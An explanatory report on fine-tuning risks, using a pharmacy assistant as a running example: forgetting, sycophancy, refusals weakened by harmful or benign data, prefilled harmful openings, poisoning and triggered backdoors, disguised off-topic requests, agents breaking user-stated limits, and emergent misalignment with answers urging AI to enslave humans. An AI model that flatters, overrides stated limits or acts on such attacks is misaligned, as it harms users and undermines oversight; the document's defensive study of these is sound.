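Training on a new task can make a model worse at old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They tried dozens of settings for both supervised training and reinforcement learning, then compared models that did equally well on the new task. Scores on unrelated tests hardly changed after reinforcement learning but fell after supervised training, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

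Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Supervised training on answers from a larger model improved instruction following more than reinforcement learning did, but it also did the most damage to the models' other abilities. A smaller step size reduced the damage, but the model then scored lower on the new task, even with more training.

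Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised training because the model trains on its own fresh answers, so it mostly shifts probability among things it might have said anyway. Training on answers written by someone else can change its behavior much more. Chen and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most cases. Supervised training on answers the model had written before training began still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

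Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation on a small network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. From the many possible sets of correct labels, they worked out the one closest to what the network already predicted. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task alone, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in their language models. They also mention a rival explanation by Lai and colleagues, that reinforcement learning forgets less because it learns from wrong answers too. In Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison of four training methods, however, the benefit seemed to come from the model's use of its own answers.

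A simulation by Chen and colleagues shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve old skills better than supervised training. The simulation first represented a model as a single bell curve that had to move from an old skill to a new one. On a scale from 0 to 1, supervised training lost 0.64 of the old skill, slightly less than the 0.70 lost with reinforcement learning. When the model had a separate curve for each skill, reinforcement learning moved one curve and left the other mostly unchanged, while supervised training lost 0.12 of the old skill. The second version is probably closer to real models, which have many skills.

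Reinforcement learning may also help with unfamiliar tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which it generalised beyond the training data better than supervised training did, though their own experiments were about forgetting.

A builder can detect forgetting by running the same tests of unrelated skills before and after fine-tuning. For the pharmacy, these might include simple arithmetic, summarising a letter and answering in Polish. KL divergence on the new task gives an earlier warning and needs no old test data, but it doesn't show which skill has declined.

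### Wrong answers after learning new facts

A company might fine-tune an assistant to teach it a new product list. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues found that models that learned new facts this way began to give wrong answers to some questions they had previously answered correctly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They asked each model every question several times, in different settings, and kept only the facts it got right every time or never. They then trained it on 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and tested it on known facts they had left out of the training.

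The model learned the question-and-answer format within one or two passes through the data. Its accuracy on the facts left out peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. The table shows the final results for the smallest model, including versions in which the researchers trained only parts of the network. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately.

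| Parts trained | Training facts | New facts learned | Earlier facts still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Known and new | 95% | 78% |
| Feed-forward layers | Known and new | 94% | 78% |
| Attention layers | Known and new | 1% | 93% |
| All | Known only | None given | 96% |

Kaplan and colleagues then used invented facts to look for the cause. A million facts about random codes caused almost no forgetting, while facts about invented names that resembled real ones caused a lot. If the network were running out of space, or learning a habit of answering regardless of what it knew, the random codes should have done harm too. New facts seem instead to interfere with similar old ones. If so, teaching an assistant about a new branch in Harbour Lane would be more likely to spoil its answers about Harbour Street than its answers about chemistry.

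*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that fine-tuning led to more factual errors when every fact in one category was new to the model, whatever the share of new facts overall. Adding a small amount of familiar material late in training reduced the errors considerably. But *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that mixing in old facts only partly solved the problem.

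Kaplan and colleagues had more success when they penalized the model for moving away from a copy saved after it had learned the format. The model still learned nearly all the new facts, but lost only about 2 points on the old ones. LoRA and other limits on the parameters left accuracy between 78% and 84%. The penalty also reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7 when the model was trained on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples.

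A builder who tests the model after each training pass can stop when its score on questions it used to get right starts to fall, while its score on the new facts keeps rising. Facts that change often, such as opening hours, are better kept in a document that the assistant reads when it answers.

### Flattery learned from approval

People may give a higher rating to an answer that agrees with them, and preference training treats the rating as a measure of quality. This can make a model too flattering and agreeable, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI attributed this partly to a training signal it had added, which was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

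The DPO loss shows how a slight bias in the ratings can grow. Suppose raters choose the more flattering of two equally correct answers 60% of the time, and the reference model gives both the same probability. Averaged over all the ratings, the loss is lowest when

p(flattering) / p(plain) = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, the ratio is 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1. With β at 0.5, it is only 2.25 to 1. These are limits that a real model may not reach, because it learns from many pairs at once and its training may stop well before then. Still, a mild preference among raters can lead the model to produce the preferred kind of response almost every time.

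User ratings are a poor way to detect flattery because flattery can raise them. A better test is to ask the assistant the same question twice, once neutrally and once with a mistaken opinion attached. If the pharmacy's assistant says not to take a double dose after missing one, but agrees to it when the customer writes "I'm fairly sure I should take two", it is favoring agreement over accuracy. The pharmacy chain can also ask pharmacists to rate correctness separately from friendliness.

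### Weakened refusals

Fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model then complied with most of the harmful requests in their test. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public dataset of benign instructions, also weakened refusals, but to a lesser extent.

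Newer models don't all react to fine-tuning in the same way. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train two such models on 5,000 Alpaca examples, either clean or with 250 harmful ones mixed in.

| Study | Model | Training data | Harmful requests answered before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
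| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Alpaca | 18% | 5% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Alpaca with 5% harmful | 18% | 96% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Alpaca | 0% | 1% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Alpaca with 5% harmful | 0% | 94% |

The exact figures aren't comparable because the studies used different test questions, and one counted only the worst answers while the other counted every failure to refuse. But harmful examples still removed most refusals in 2026, while clean Alpaca data did no damage to these two models. Other harmless data sometimes does weaken safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school maths problems substantially weakened the safety of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Training settings may partly explain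 the conflicting results, since Qi and colleagues found more damage with larger step sizes and smaller batches.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, suggest why some harmless data weakens a model's refusals more than other harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless requests that it tended to refuse, paired with harmless answers. When a simple surface feature identified these requests, the model seems to have learned to ignore that feature, and it afterwards failed to refuse only 5% of harmful requests. When no such feature was available, it failed to refuse 69%, apparently because it had learned to refuse less in general. Before fine-tuning, the model had refused about the same share of the training requests in both cases. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

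This matters to companies that want to correct an overcautious assistant. If the pharmacy's assistant refuses to state the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, the chain may reasonably train it to answer such questions. That training would teach the model to replace refusals with answers, a change that Wang and colleagues found could spread to harmful requests.

Filters that look for harmful content don't reliably prevent this. *DataShield* (2026) describes findings that standard filters miss the harmless-looking examples that do the damage. Li and colleagues tested an attack that uses ten harmless question-and-answer pairs, and it reduced refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 6% in Llama 3.2 3B and from 100% to 22% in Qwen3 4B.

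Adding examples of refusals to the training data makes a model less likely to comply with harmful requests, but only up to a point. When Qi and colleagues combined 100 harmful examples with 100 safe ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 23% of harmful requests instead of 91.8%. With Alpaca, 500 safe examples cut the figure from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 did no better. A builder should test the model on a fixed set of harmful requests before and after every round of fine-tuning. The set should include harmless questions that sound risky, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise pass.

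### Safety in the first few words

Refusals may be easy to remove because much safety training affects only how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

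The probability of an answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. Suppose a base model begins a harmful answer with probability 0.9 and then continues it with probability 0.8, so the full answer has probability 0.72. If safety training cuts the probability of the opening to 0.001 but doesn't change the probability of continuing, the probability of the full answer falls to 0.0008. But if anything gets the model past the opening, it still continues with probability 0.8.

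Qi and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The token probabilities of the safety-trained and base models differed most in the first few tokens of a harmful answer. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of such an answer, Llama 2's chat model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model anything deeper. People who write example answers don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses at once never produces the harmful openings from which it could learn to recover. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical argument that covers both supervised training and DPO. Once an answer has begun, a base model already predicts a consistent continuation well, so the gradients on later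 tokens are small and training barely changes the model's predictions for them.

Qi and colleagues proposed training the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. They used 256 harmful requests, often followed by the opening of a harmful answer, along with ordinary requests paired with the model's original answers so that it would stay useful. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the retrained model continued harmfully 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. Its score in a general comparison of answer quality fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo its safety training.

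To protect a model during later fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues penalised changes to the first five tokens of an answer much more than changes to later ones. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 complied with 4.6% of harmful requests instead of 88.9%. Training on harmless dialogue summaries raised harmful compliance to 23.4% without the penalty and 3.2% with it, while the quality of the summaries hardly changed. The penalty reduced accuracy in mathematics from 41.7% to 37.4%. A company that offers fine-tuning can apply such a penalty to every customer's training, but anyone who has the weights can leave it out.

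Later research has tried to extend safety training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used preference training in stages and suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models can recognise a harmful answer partway through, and refuse more readily, if the software inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the request before it commits to an answer. The paper still describes current models' safety training as shallow, but its source for this is the 2024 work, and detailed measurements on the largest commercial models are scarce.

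### Who supplies the data

Developers get fine-tuning data from contractors and employees, who write and compare answers, and from users, who rate the replies they get. Many also download public datasets or have a stronger model write the answers. Staff at the software company Databricks wrote the Dolly dataset, for example, while an OpenAI model generated the answers in the Alpaca dataset. A model can write thousands of answers cheaply, but the answers contain its mistakes and habits. Some developers collect no data and instead download a finished LoRA file from a stranger, and that file may contain a backdoor.

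Li and colleagues tested how bad instruction data affects models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They altered 10% of Alpaca's 52,000 examples to make the models refuse ordinary requests, and the models then refused 24% to 27% of them. When the same share of examples promoted a brand instead, the models named it in only 4% to 7.4% of answers. Attacks tied to a cue worked much better. With 1% of examples altered, the models added planted computer code to 64.5% to 71.5% of answers on a chosen topic, but to no more than 1.5% of other answers. That 1% is still about 520 examples, and Souly and colleagues found that the number of bad examples matters more than their share.

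Some results were less alarming. Attacks in one language had no effect in others, although an earlier study of larger models reported success rates above 90%. An attack meant to make answers about a politician negative made them positive instead, so an attacker can't always predict the effect.

Repairing a poisoned model is also unreliable. Li and colleagues gave backdoored models 50 examples of proper refusals. The attack success rate fell from 56% to 6% in Qwen3 4B but rose from 82% to 88% in Llama 3.2 3B. An ordinary safety test may not reveal that a model needs repair. Qi and colleagues (2023) built a backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger and 63.3% of those with it.

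The DPO loss gives a rough idea of the risk from false ratings. Suppose 60 of 100 honest raters prefer a careful answer to a careless one. With β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the loss is lowest when the careful answer is about 58 times as likely as the careless one. If someone adds 30 false ratings for the careless answer, it wins by 70 to 60, and the loss is now lowest when it is almost 5 times as likely as the careful one. If 95 of the honest raters had preferred the careful answer, it would still have won despite the 30 false ratings. Ratings are therefore easiest to manipulate where honest raters disagree or where few of them have rated the answers.

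Besides checking who wrote each example, the pharmacy chain should record who gave each rating and limit how many ratings one person can supply. A pharmacist should also review any medical answers that another model wrote. Even a small set of bad answers on one subject can change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones.

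## Limiting an assistant to one job

The pharmacy's assistant is meant to do a narrow job and leave medical questions to a pharmacist. But the model it runs on can also write poems, solve equations and suggest doses. The chain can tell the model not to do these things, train it not to, block such requests before they reach it, or use a model that can't do them. Instructions, training and blocking all leave the ability in the model, so anyone who gets past them may get a competent answer. Removing the ability protects better, but it takes far more work, most of which has to happen before a company like the pharmacy chain receives the model.

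### Instructions in the system prompt

The easiest way to limit the assistant is to add a few sentences to the system prompt, which the chain can write in an afternoon and change at any time. But these instructions only make a refusal a more likely continuation, and only if the model identifies a request as off-topic.

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how often this works. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants with different jobs. Each prompt listed what the assistant could and couldn't do, and included sample answers and a standard refusal. They gave each assistant 50 questions about its job and 3,351 exam questions on other subjects. They also had a model rewrite the exam questions to resemble the assistant's normal work without changing the answers. The table shows some of the English results.

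| Model | Proper questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
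| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The main comparison covered 12 models that anyone can download. On average, they refused about 70% of plain off-topic questions and 26% of disguised ones. They also refused about 12% of the questions they were supposed to answer. The best commercial models did far better, though Lei and colleagues report that an additional disguise got even GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a programming question outside their assigned job.

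Refusal rates also depended on the language. Gemma 3 27B refused 94% of plain off-topic questions in English but only 50% in Chinese. Letting a model reason before it answered had no consistent effect. It lowered refusals of disguised questions from 17% to 4% in Qwen3 32B but raised them from 24% to 93% in Qwen3 30B.

An assistant limited to one job is more likely to answer off-topic questions once it has answered one. When Llama 3.3 70B played a human resources assistant, it refused 69% of disguised off-topic questions at the start of a conversation, but only 3% after it had answered one. Its refusals of plain off-topic questions fell from almost 100% to 53%. This is probably because an off-topic answer earlier in the conversation makes another one a more likely continuation, just as the opening of a harmful answer makes the rest of that answer more likely.

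Lei and colleagues added a reminder to return to the system prompt after each question. Llama 3.3 70B then refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still answered 98% of proper ones. But with the same reminder, Gemma 3 27B answered only 37% of proper questions, down from 74%. Builders therefore have to test the reminder on the model they will use.

Exam questions are also easier to recognise as off-topic than the requests that matter most to the pharmacy. "Can I order these with ibuprofen?" is a delivery question, while "Can I take these with ibuprofen?" is a medical one. Newer models may be better at such distinctions, but instructions still fail in 2026. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested agents on computer security tasks that they could complete only by breaking limits stated by the user. The agents broke those limits in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model, and the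 rates differed widely even between equally capable models.

### Training on answers and refusals

The chain can also fine-tune the model on proper requests paired with good answers and off-topic requests paired with refusals. Fine-tuning takes staff time and a modest amount of computing. Unlike a system prompt, it can also make the assistant better at its job.

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared this with other methods in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had to do language tasks, such as summarising, and refuse mathematics and programming. In another, it had to do the reverse. Each experiment's training data contained 2,048 on-topic requests and 2,048 off-topic ones. The researchers then tested the model on kinds of off-topic request that it had seen in training and kinds that it hadn't. The ranges below cover both experiments.

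| Method | Proper requests wrongly refused | Familiar off-topic kinds refused | Unfamiliar off-topic kinds refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 10–16% | 33–70% | 28–42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0–1% | 95–99% | 28–52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54–78% |
| Circuit breaking (a form of unlearning) | 10–16% | 100% | 79–96% |
| Gate that reads the model's internal activity | 4–19% | 100% | 91–93% |

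Supervised fine-tuning almost eliminated wrong refusals, and the model refused nearly all off-topic requests of familiar kinds. But when the job was language tasks, it refused only 28% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 42% with the system prompt alone. The model had learned to refuse certain subjects, not everything outside its job.

When Yunis and colleagues added more kinds of off-topic requests to the training data, models trained with supervised fine-tuning became much better at refusing unfamiliar ones. Most methods also worked quite well with as few as 128 examples, so the pharmacy chain should spend its time on variety. It could write refusals for homework, legal questions, poems and many kinds of medical questions. It should also include allowed requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as the delivery question about ibuprofen, or the assistant may learn to refuse anything that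 mentions a medicine.

This training leaves the unwanted abilities in place. Yunis and colleagues compared the network's internal activity before and after training and found that supervised fine-tuning and preference training changed it only near the end of the prompt. That resembles the shallow safety training that Qi and colleagues described. Later fine-tuning for another purpose can weaken the refusals, and narrow training can also change behaviour outside the job.

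### A gate in front of the model

A gate is a separate classifier that scores each request before the model answers. If the score is too high, the software sends a fixed reply or passes the customer to an employee. The model keeps all its abilities but doesn't answer the requests that the gate stops.

The gate that Yunis and colleagues tested was a small network that read the main model's internal activity as it processed a request. They trained only the small network, so the main model's answers stayed the same, but running the gate added some time to each request. The gate was the most consistent method on unfamiliar kinds of request, but it wrongly refused up to 19% of proper ones and worked less well with smaller models.

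Training such a gate takes examples of off-topic requests, and nobody can list every kind. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, avoided this by using only on-topic requests. Their software breaks the activity in each layer of the main model into features, which are patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts. It records which features in one layer tend to follow which features in the previous layer. A new request that produces unusual sequences gets a high score.

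This method had much more trouble with off-topic requests close to the job than with distant ones. With a 2-billion-parameter model, it did especially badly on a dataset that divides requests into 150 narrow purposes, including banking and customer support. Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that the features were too coarse, so requests with different purposes activated many of the same ones. A request to change a delivery date, for example, might activate many of the same features as a request to change a dose.

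#### Setting the threshold

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 500 are out of scope. The gate stops 95% of those 500 and wrongly stops 2% of the other 9,500.

out-of-scope requests that slip through = 500 × 0.05 = 25

proper requests refused = 9,500 × 0.02 = 190

share of refusals that are mistakes = 190 / (475 + 190) ≈ 29%

Proper requests outnumber out-of-scope ones by 19 to 1, so even a 2% error rate on them produces many mistaken refusals. If only 50 of the 10,000 requests were out of scope, 81% of refusals would be mistakes. In a test with equal numbers of proper and out-of-scope requests, only about 2% of refusals would be. A test set therefore needs a realistic mix of requests, or the chain has to adjust the result for the mix it expects.

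The chain can choose the score at which the gate refuses a request. With a lower threshold, the gate stops more out-of-scope requests but also refuses more proper ones. The next table extends the example, assuming that the scores for both kinds of request form bell curves of equal width.

| Out-of-scope requests stopped | Proper requests wrongly stopped | Slip through | Proper requests refused | Refusals that are mistakes |
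|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 0.5% | 65 | 48 | 10% |
| 95% | 2% | 25 | 190 | 29% |
| 98% | 5% | 10 | 475 | 49% |
| 99.2% | 10% | 4 | 950 | 66% |

Going from 95% to 98% prevents 15 out-of-scope answers but causes another 285 proper requests to be refused, or 19 for each answer prevented. That makes sense only if an out-of-scope answer is at least 19 times as bad as a needless refusal. Going on to 99.2% causes nearly 80 needless refusals for each additional answer prevented. If a refusal means that a customer waits two minutes for a pharmacist, the chain might accept that rate to avoid wrong doses, but it would be absurd to accept it just to stop the assistant from writing poems.

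Real gates may do worse than the one in this example. At the rates Yunis and colleagues measured on unfamiliar requests, the gate would let through 35 to 45 out-of-scope requests and refuse 380 to 1,805 proper ones. In an early, crude version of Shaheen and Mendelson's method, a threshold that correctly classified 95% of one group misclassified 39% to 45% of the other. If the first group were the out-of-scope requests, such a gate would refuse at least 3,700 of the pharmacy's proper requests.

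### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove an ability from a finished model. In circuit breaking, a method that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024 to prevent dangerous answers, the developer supplies texts that the model should still handle and texts that it should not. For texts it should handle, training keeps the network's internal activity close to what it was. For the others, training pushes the activity away from its original direction. If a and b are lists of numbers that record the activity before and after training, the penalty on an unwanted text is

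max(0, cos(a, b))

The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, as (3, 4) and (4, −3) are. Training therefore stops pushing the new activity away from the old once the two are at right angles. The later layers can no longer use the new activity, and the model's output breaks down. A customer might see garbled text, so the pharmacy's software would have to detect this and show a polite refusal.

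Circuit breaking takes much less compute than pretraining a new model. It did better than supervised fine-tuning when Yunis and colleagues had only a few kinds of off-topic request to train on. But they found it hard to tune, because a few more or fewer training steps changed performance a lot. The trained model also refused as many proper requests as a model given only the system prompt, because circuit breaking doesn't teach a model to do its job better.

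The knowledge also seems to stay in the model, where further training can restore it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that someone with access to the parameters can usually undo existing methods within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. In the paper's own experiments, harmless fine-tuning on general text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. If the pharmacy bought a model that had unlearned medical advice, fine-tuning it on delivery questions might accidentally restore the ability.

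### Filtering a subject out of pretraining

A model can't recover knowledge it never had, so a developer can instead remove a subject from the raw text before pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues did this with biology relevant to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each.

The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which amounted to 8.4% of the main pretraining text. A milder filter, used in the last training phase, had a small classifier review those documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training. But a developer who already has a model would need to pretrain a new one to use this method.

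When the filtered models judged possible answers to questions about the removed subject one at a time, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology. They then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject to try to restore the knowledge. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best protections added after pretraining. Someone determined could train for longer, although good data on such subjects is expensive. The research dataset used in these attacks and its tests together cost more than $200,000 to create.

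The protection failed when O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing facts with the question. They wrote 1,000 questions that were easy to answer from the summary of a scientific paper, and the filtered models answered them well when given the summary, because they could still read and reason. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it works well alongside filtering. None of the defenses the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

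A pharmacy assistant that reads patient leaflets could give medical advice even if its pretraining text contained nothing about medicine. A pharmacy chain can therefore give the leaflets only to a version of the assistant for pharmacists. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for trusted users of commercial models.

#### Removing words instead of documents

If a page about a pharmacy's parking contains one paragraph on doses, a document filter has to keep or remove the whole page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, the model still processed the medical tokens, but the training program left them out of the loss, as supervised fine-tuning does with the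 tokens of the question. In another, the program also replaced them with a blank marker.

Filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical ability. A model trained on unfiltered text would need only about 1/7,000 of the computing to predict medical articles as well as the largest model trained with token filtering, and about 1/30 to match the largest one trained with document filtering. Both effects grew with model size, although even the largest model was small by current standards.

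The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on biology or other subjects. But they still answered medical questions, and their answers to common health questions were correct only a tenth as often as an unfiltered model's. For a pharmacy, a model that makes up a dose is worse than one that gives the right dose. Filtering therefore needs to be combined with training the model to refuse. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did.

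The filter also has a threshold, which Rathi and Radford varied so that it removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. A lower threshold removes more medical text but also more useful text. The pharmacy's assistant also needs to know some medicine to recognise an emergency, such as when a customer writing about a late delivery mentions taking twelve tablets at once.

Filtering also works better for facts than for habits. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which removing toxic text from pretraining sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suspect that precise facts come from a small share of documents, while rudeness or a readiness to help with anything doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If so, filtering could make a model ignorant of medicine but wouldn't stop it from being too willing to give advice.

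### A small model for one job

The last option is a small model that can do the job and little else. It would be cheaper to run and perhaps easier to check. Training such a model only on text about the job can fail, because a narrow skill may depend on broader ones.

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) describe an artificial task that small networks learned only when they were also trained on easier ones. Each input included 64 binary digits, and the networks had to say whether the number of ones among certain digits was odd or even. Four easy tasks each used a different group of four digits, and the hard task used all 16 of those digits. Of the 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the hard one, but none of the 40 trained on the hard task alone learned it, even after two billion examples.

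There are about 635,000 ways to choose four digits out of 64, but nearly 500 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that has learned the four easy tasks only has to combine four results. Michaud and colleagues stress that the task is contrived and that some real skills don't need broad training. A pharmacy assistant probably does need it, because it has to understand misspelled questions, dates and complaints before it can help with deliveries.

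A developer can instead make a smaller model from a large general one. In distillation, a new small model learns to match the large model's probabilities for each next token in text about the job. The small model can copy the large model's mistakes along with its skills. In pruning, the developer deletes the parts of a model that seem to matter least for the job, then trains the rest to recover lost performance.

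Michaud and colleagues compared pruning and distillation on predicting Python code. They pruned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and distilled small models from one with 8 billion. For a given size and amount of training data, pruning gave better predictions than distillation or training from scratch.

But the pruned model may have kept skills other than Python. Deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least useful for Python, once the model had been trained further. This suggests that the Python skill isn't stored in a separate set of parts, so a developer can't simply cut out everything else. The researchers didn't test whether the pruned model had lost its other skills, and they acknowledge that a better pruning method might separate skills more cleanly.

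In small networks trained on artificial tasks, researchers pruned a network for one task and could often partly restore an unrelated task with a little more training. If they trained the network before pruning with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero, they could not restore the unrelated task. The same penalty might not remove a language model's ability to give medical advice.

A small model isn't necessarily better at sticking to its assigned job, either. In the tests by Lei and colleagues, a general Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters refused only 19% of plain off-topic questions and 1% of disguised ones. Such a model would still answer customers' off-topic questions, though perhaps less well than a large model would.

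### Choosing a limit by the possible harm

An assistant sometimes shouldn't give an answer even if it is correct. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that explains how to set up a clinical research platform. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, a correct answer could still break regulations or professional rules. The pharmacy chain should therefore base its limits on the possible consequences of an out-of-scope answer, as well as on how often the model is wrong.

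Combining limits helps, but less than multiplying their error rates suggests. Requests that get past the gate probably look like proper ones, so they are also more likely to get past the model. If 25 requests pass the gate, seven or eight get an answer if the model refuses 70% of them, but 18 or 19 do if it refuses only 26%. The table matches combinations of limits to the harm they need to prevent.

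| What an out-of-scope answer could do | Example | Suitable limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste a little money or embarrass the company | A poem or help with homework | A system prompt, with a reminder if tests show that it helps | Disguised requests often get through |
| Mislead someone in a way that staff can put right | Wrong advice about a rival's delivery charges | A system prompt and fine-tuning on varied refusals | Unfamiliar kinds of request can get through |
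| Injure a customer or break professional rules | Advice to double a dose | A system prompt, fine-tuning and a gate with a low threshold that passes requests to a pharmacist | A few requests get through, and pharmacists receive many that the assistant could have handled |
| Injure a customer, where even a few such answers would be unacceptable | Advice about a medicine that is dangerous in slightly wrong amounts | A fixed set of replies approved by a pharmacist, from which the model can only choose | The model can choose the wrong reply, and customers get less help |
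| Help someone harm many people | Weapons-related biology in a model that anyone can download | Filtering before pretraining, combined with circuit breaking | Further training combined with supplied documents can defeat both |

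## When narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its answers on subjects that the training data never mentions. Suppose the pharmacy chain fine-tunes its assistant on old chat logs in which employees sometimes gave careless advice about doses. The assistant will probably learn to do the same, but it may also begin to recommend reckless investments, or worse. When fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples causes harmful behaviour on unrelated questions, researchers call it emergent misalignment. Harmless examples can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated questions in odd ways, and nobody can yet reliably predict these changes by reading the data.

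### The insecure-code experiment

In the best-known case, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). Every answer in the training data consisted only of code with a security flaw, and the requests didn't mention security. As one would expect, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming requests.

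The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values and, separately, for coherence, so that incoherent answers wouldn't count as misaligned. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, the model suggested hiring a hitman.

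The eight questions had been selected, however. The rate was 6% on a wider set of 48 questions, which the team had fixed in advance, as Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Neither figure estimates how often an ordinary customer would see such an answer.

In control experiments, models trained the same way on secure code did not show anything similar. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the users in the training examples had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Because the insecure code was the same, its flaws alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the answers imply. Giving flawed code to an unsuspecting user implies carelessness or malice, but giving it to a teacher who asked for it is helpful.

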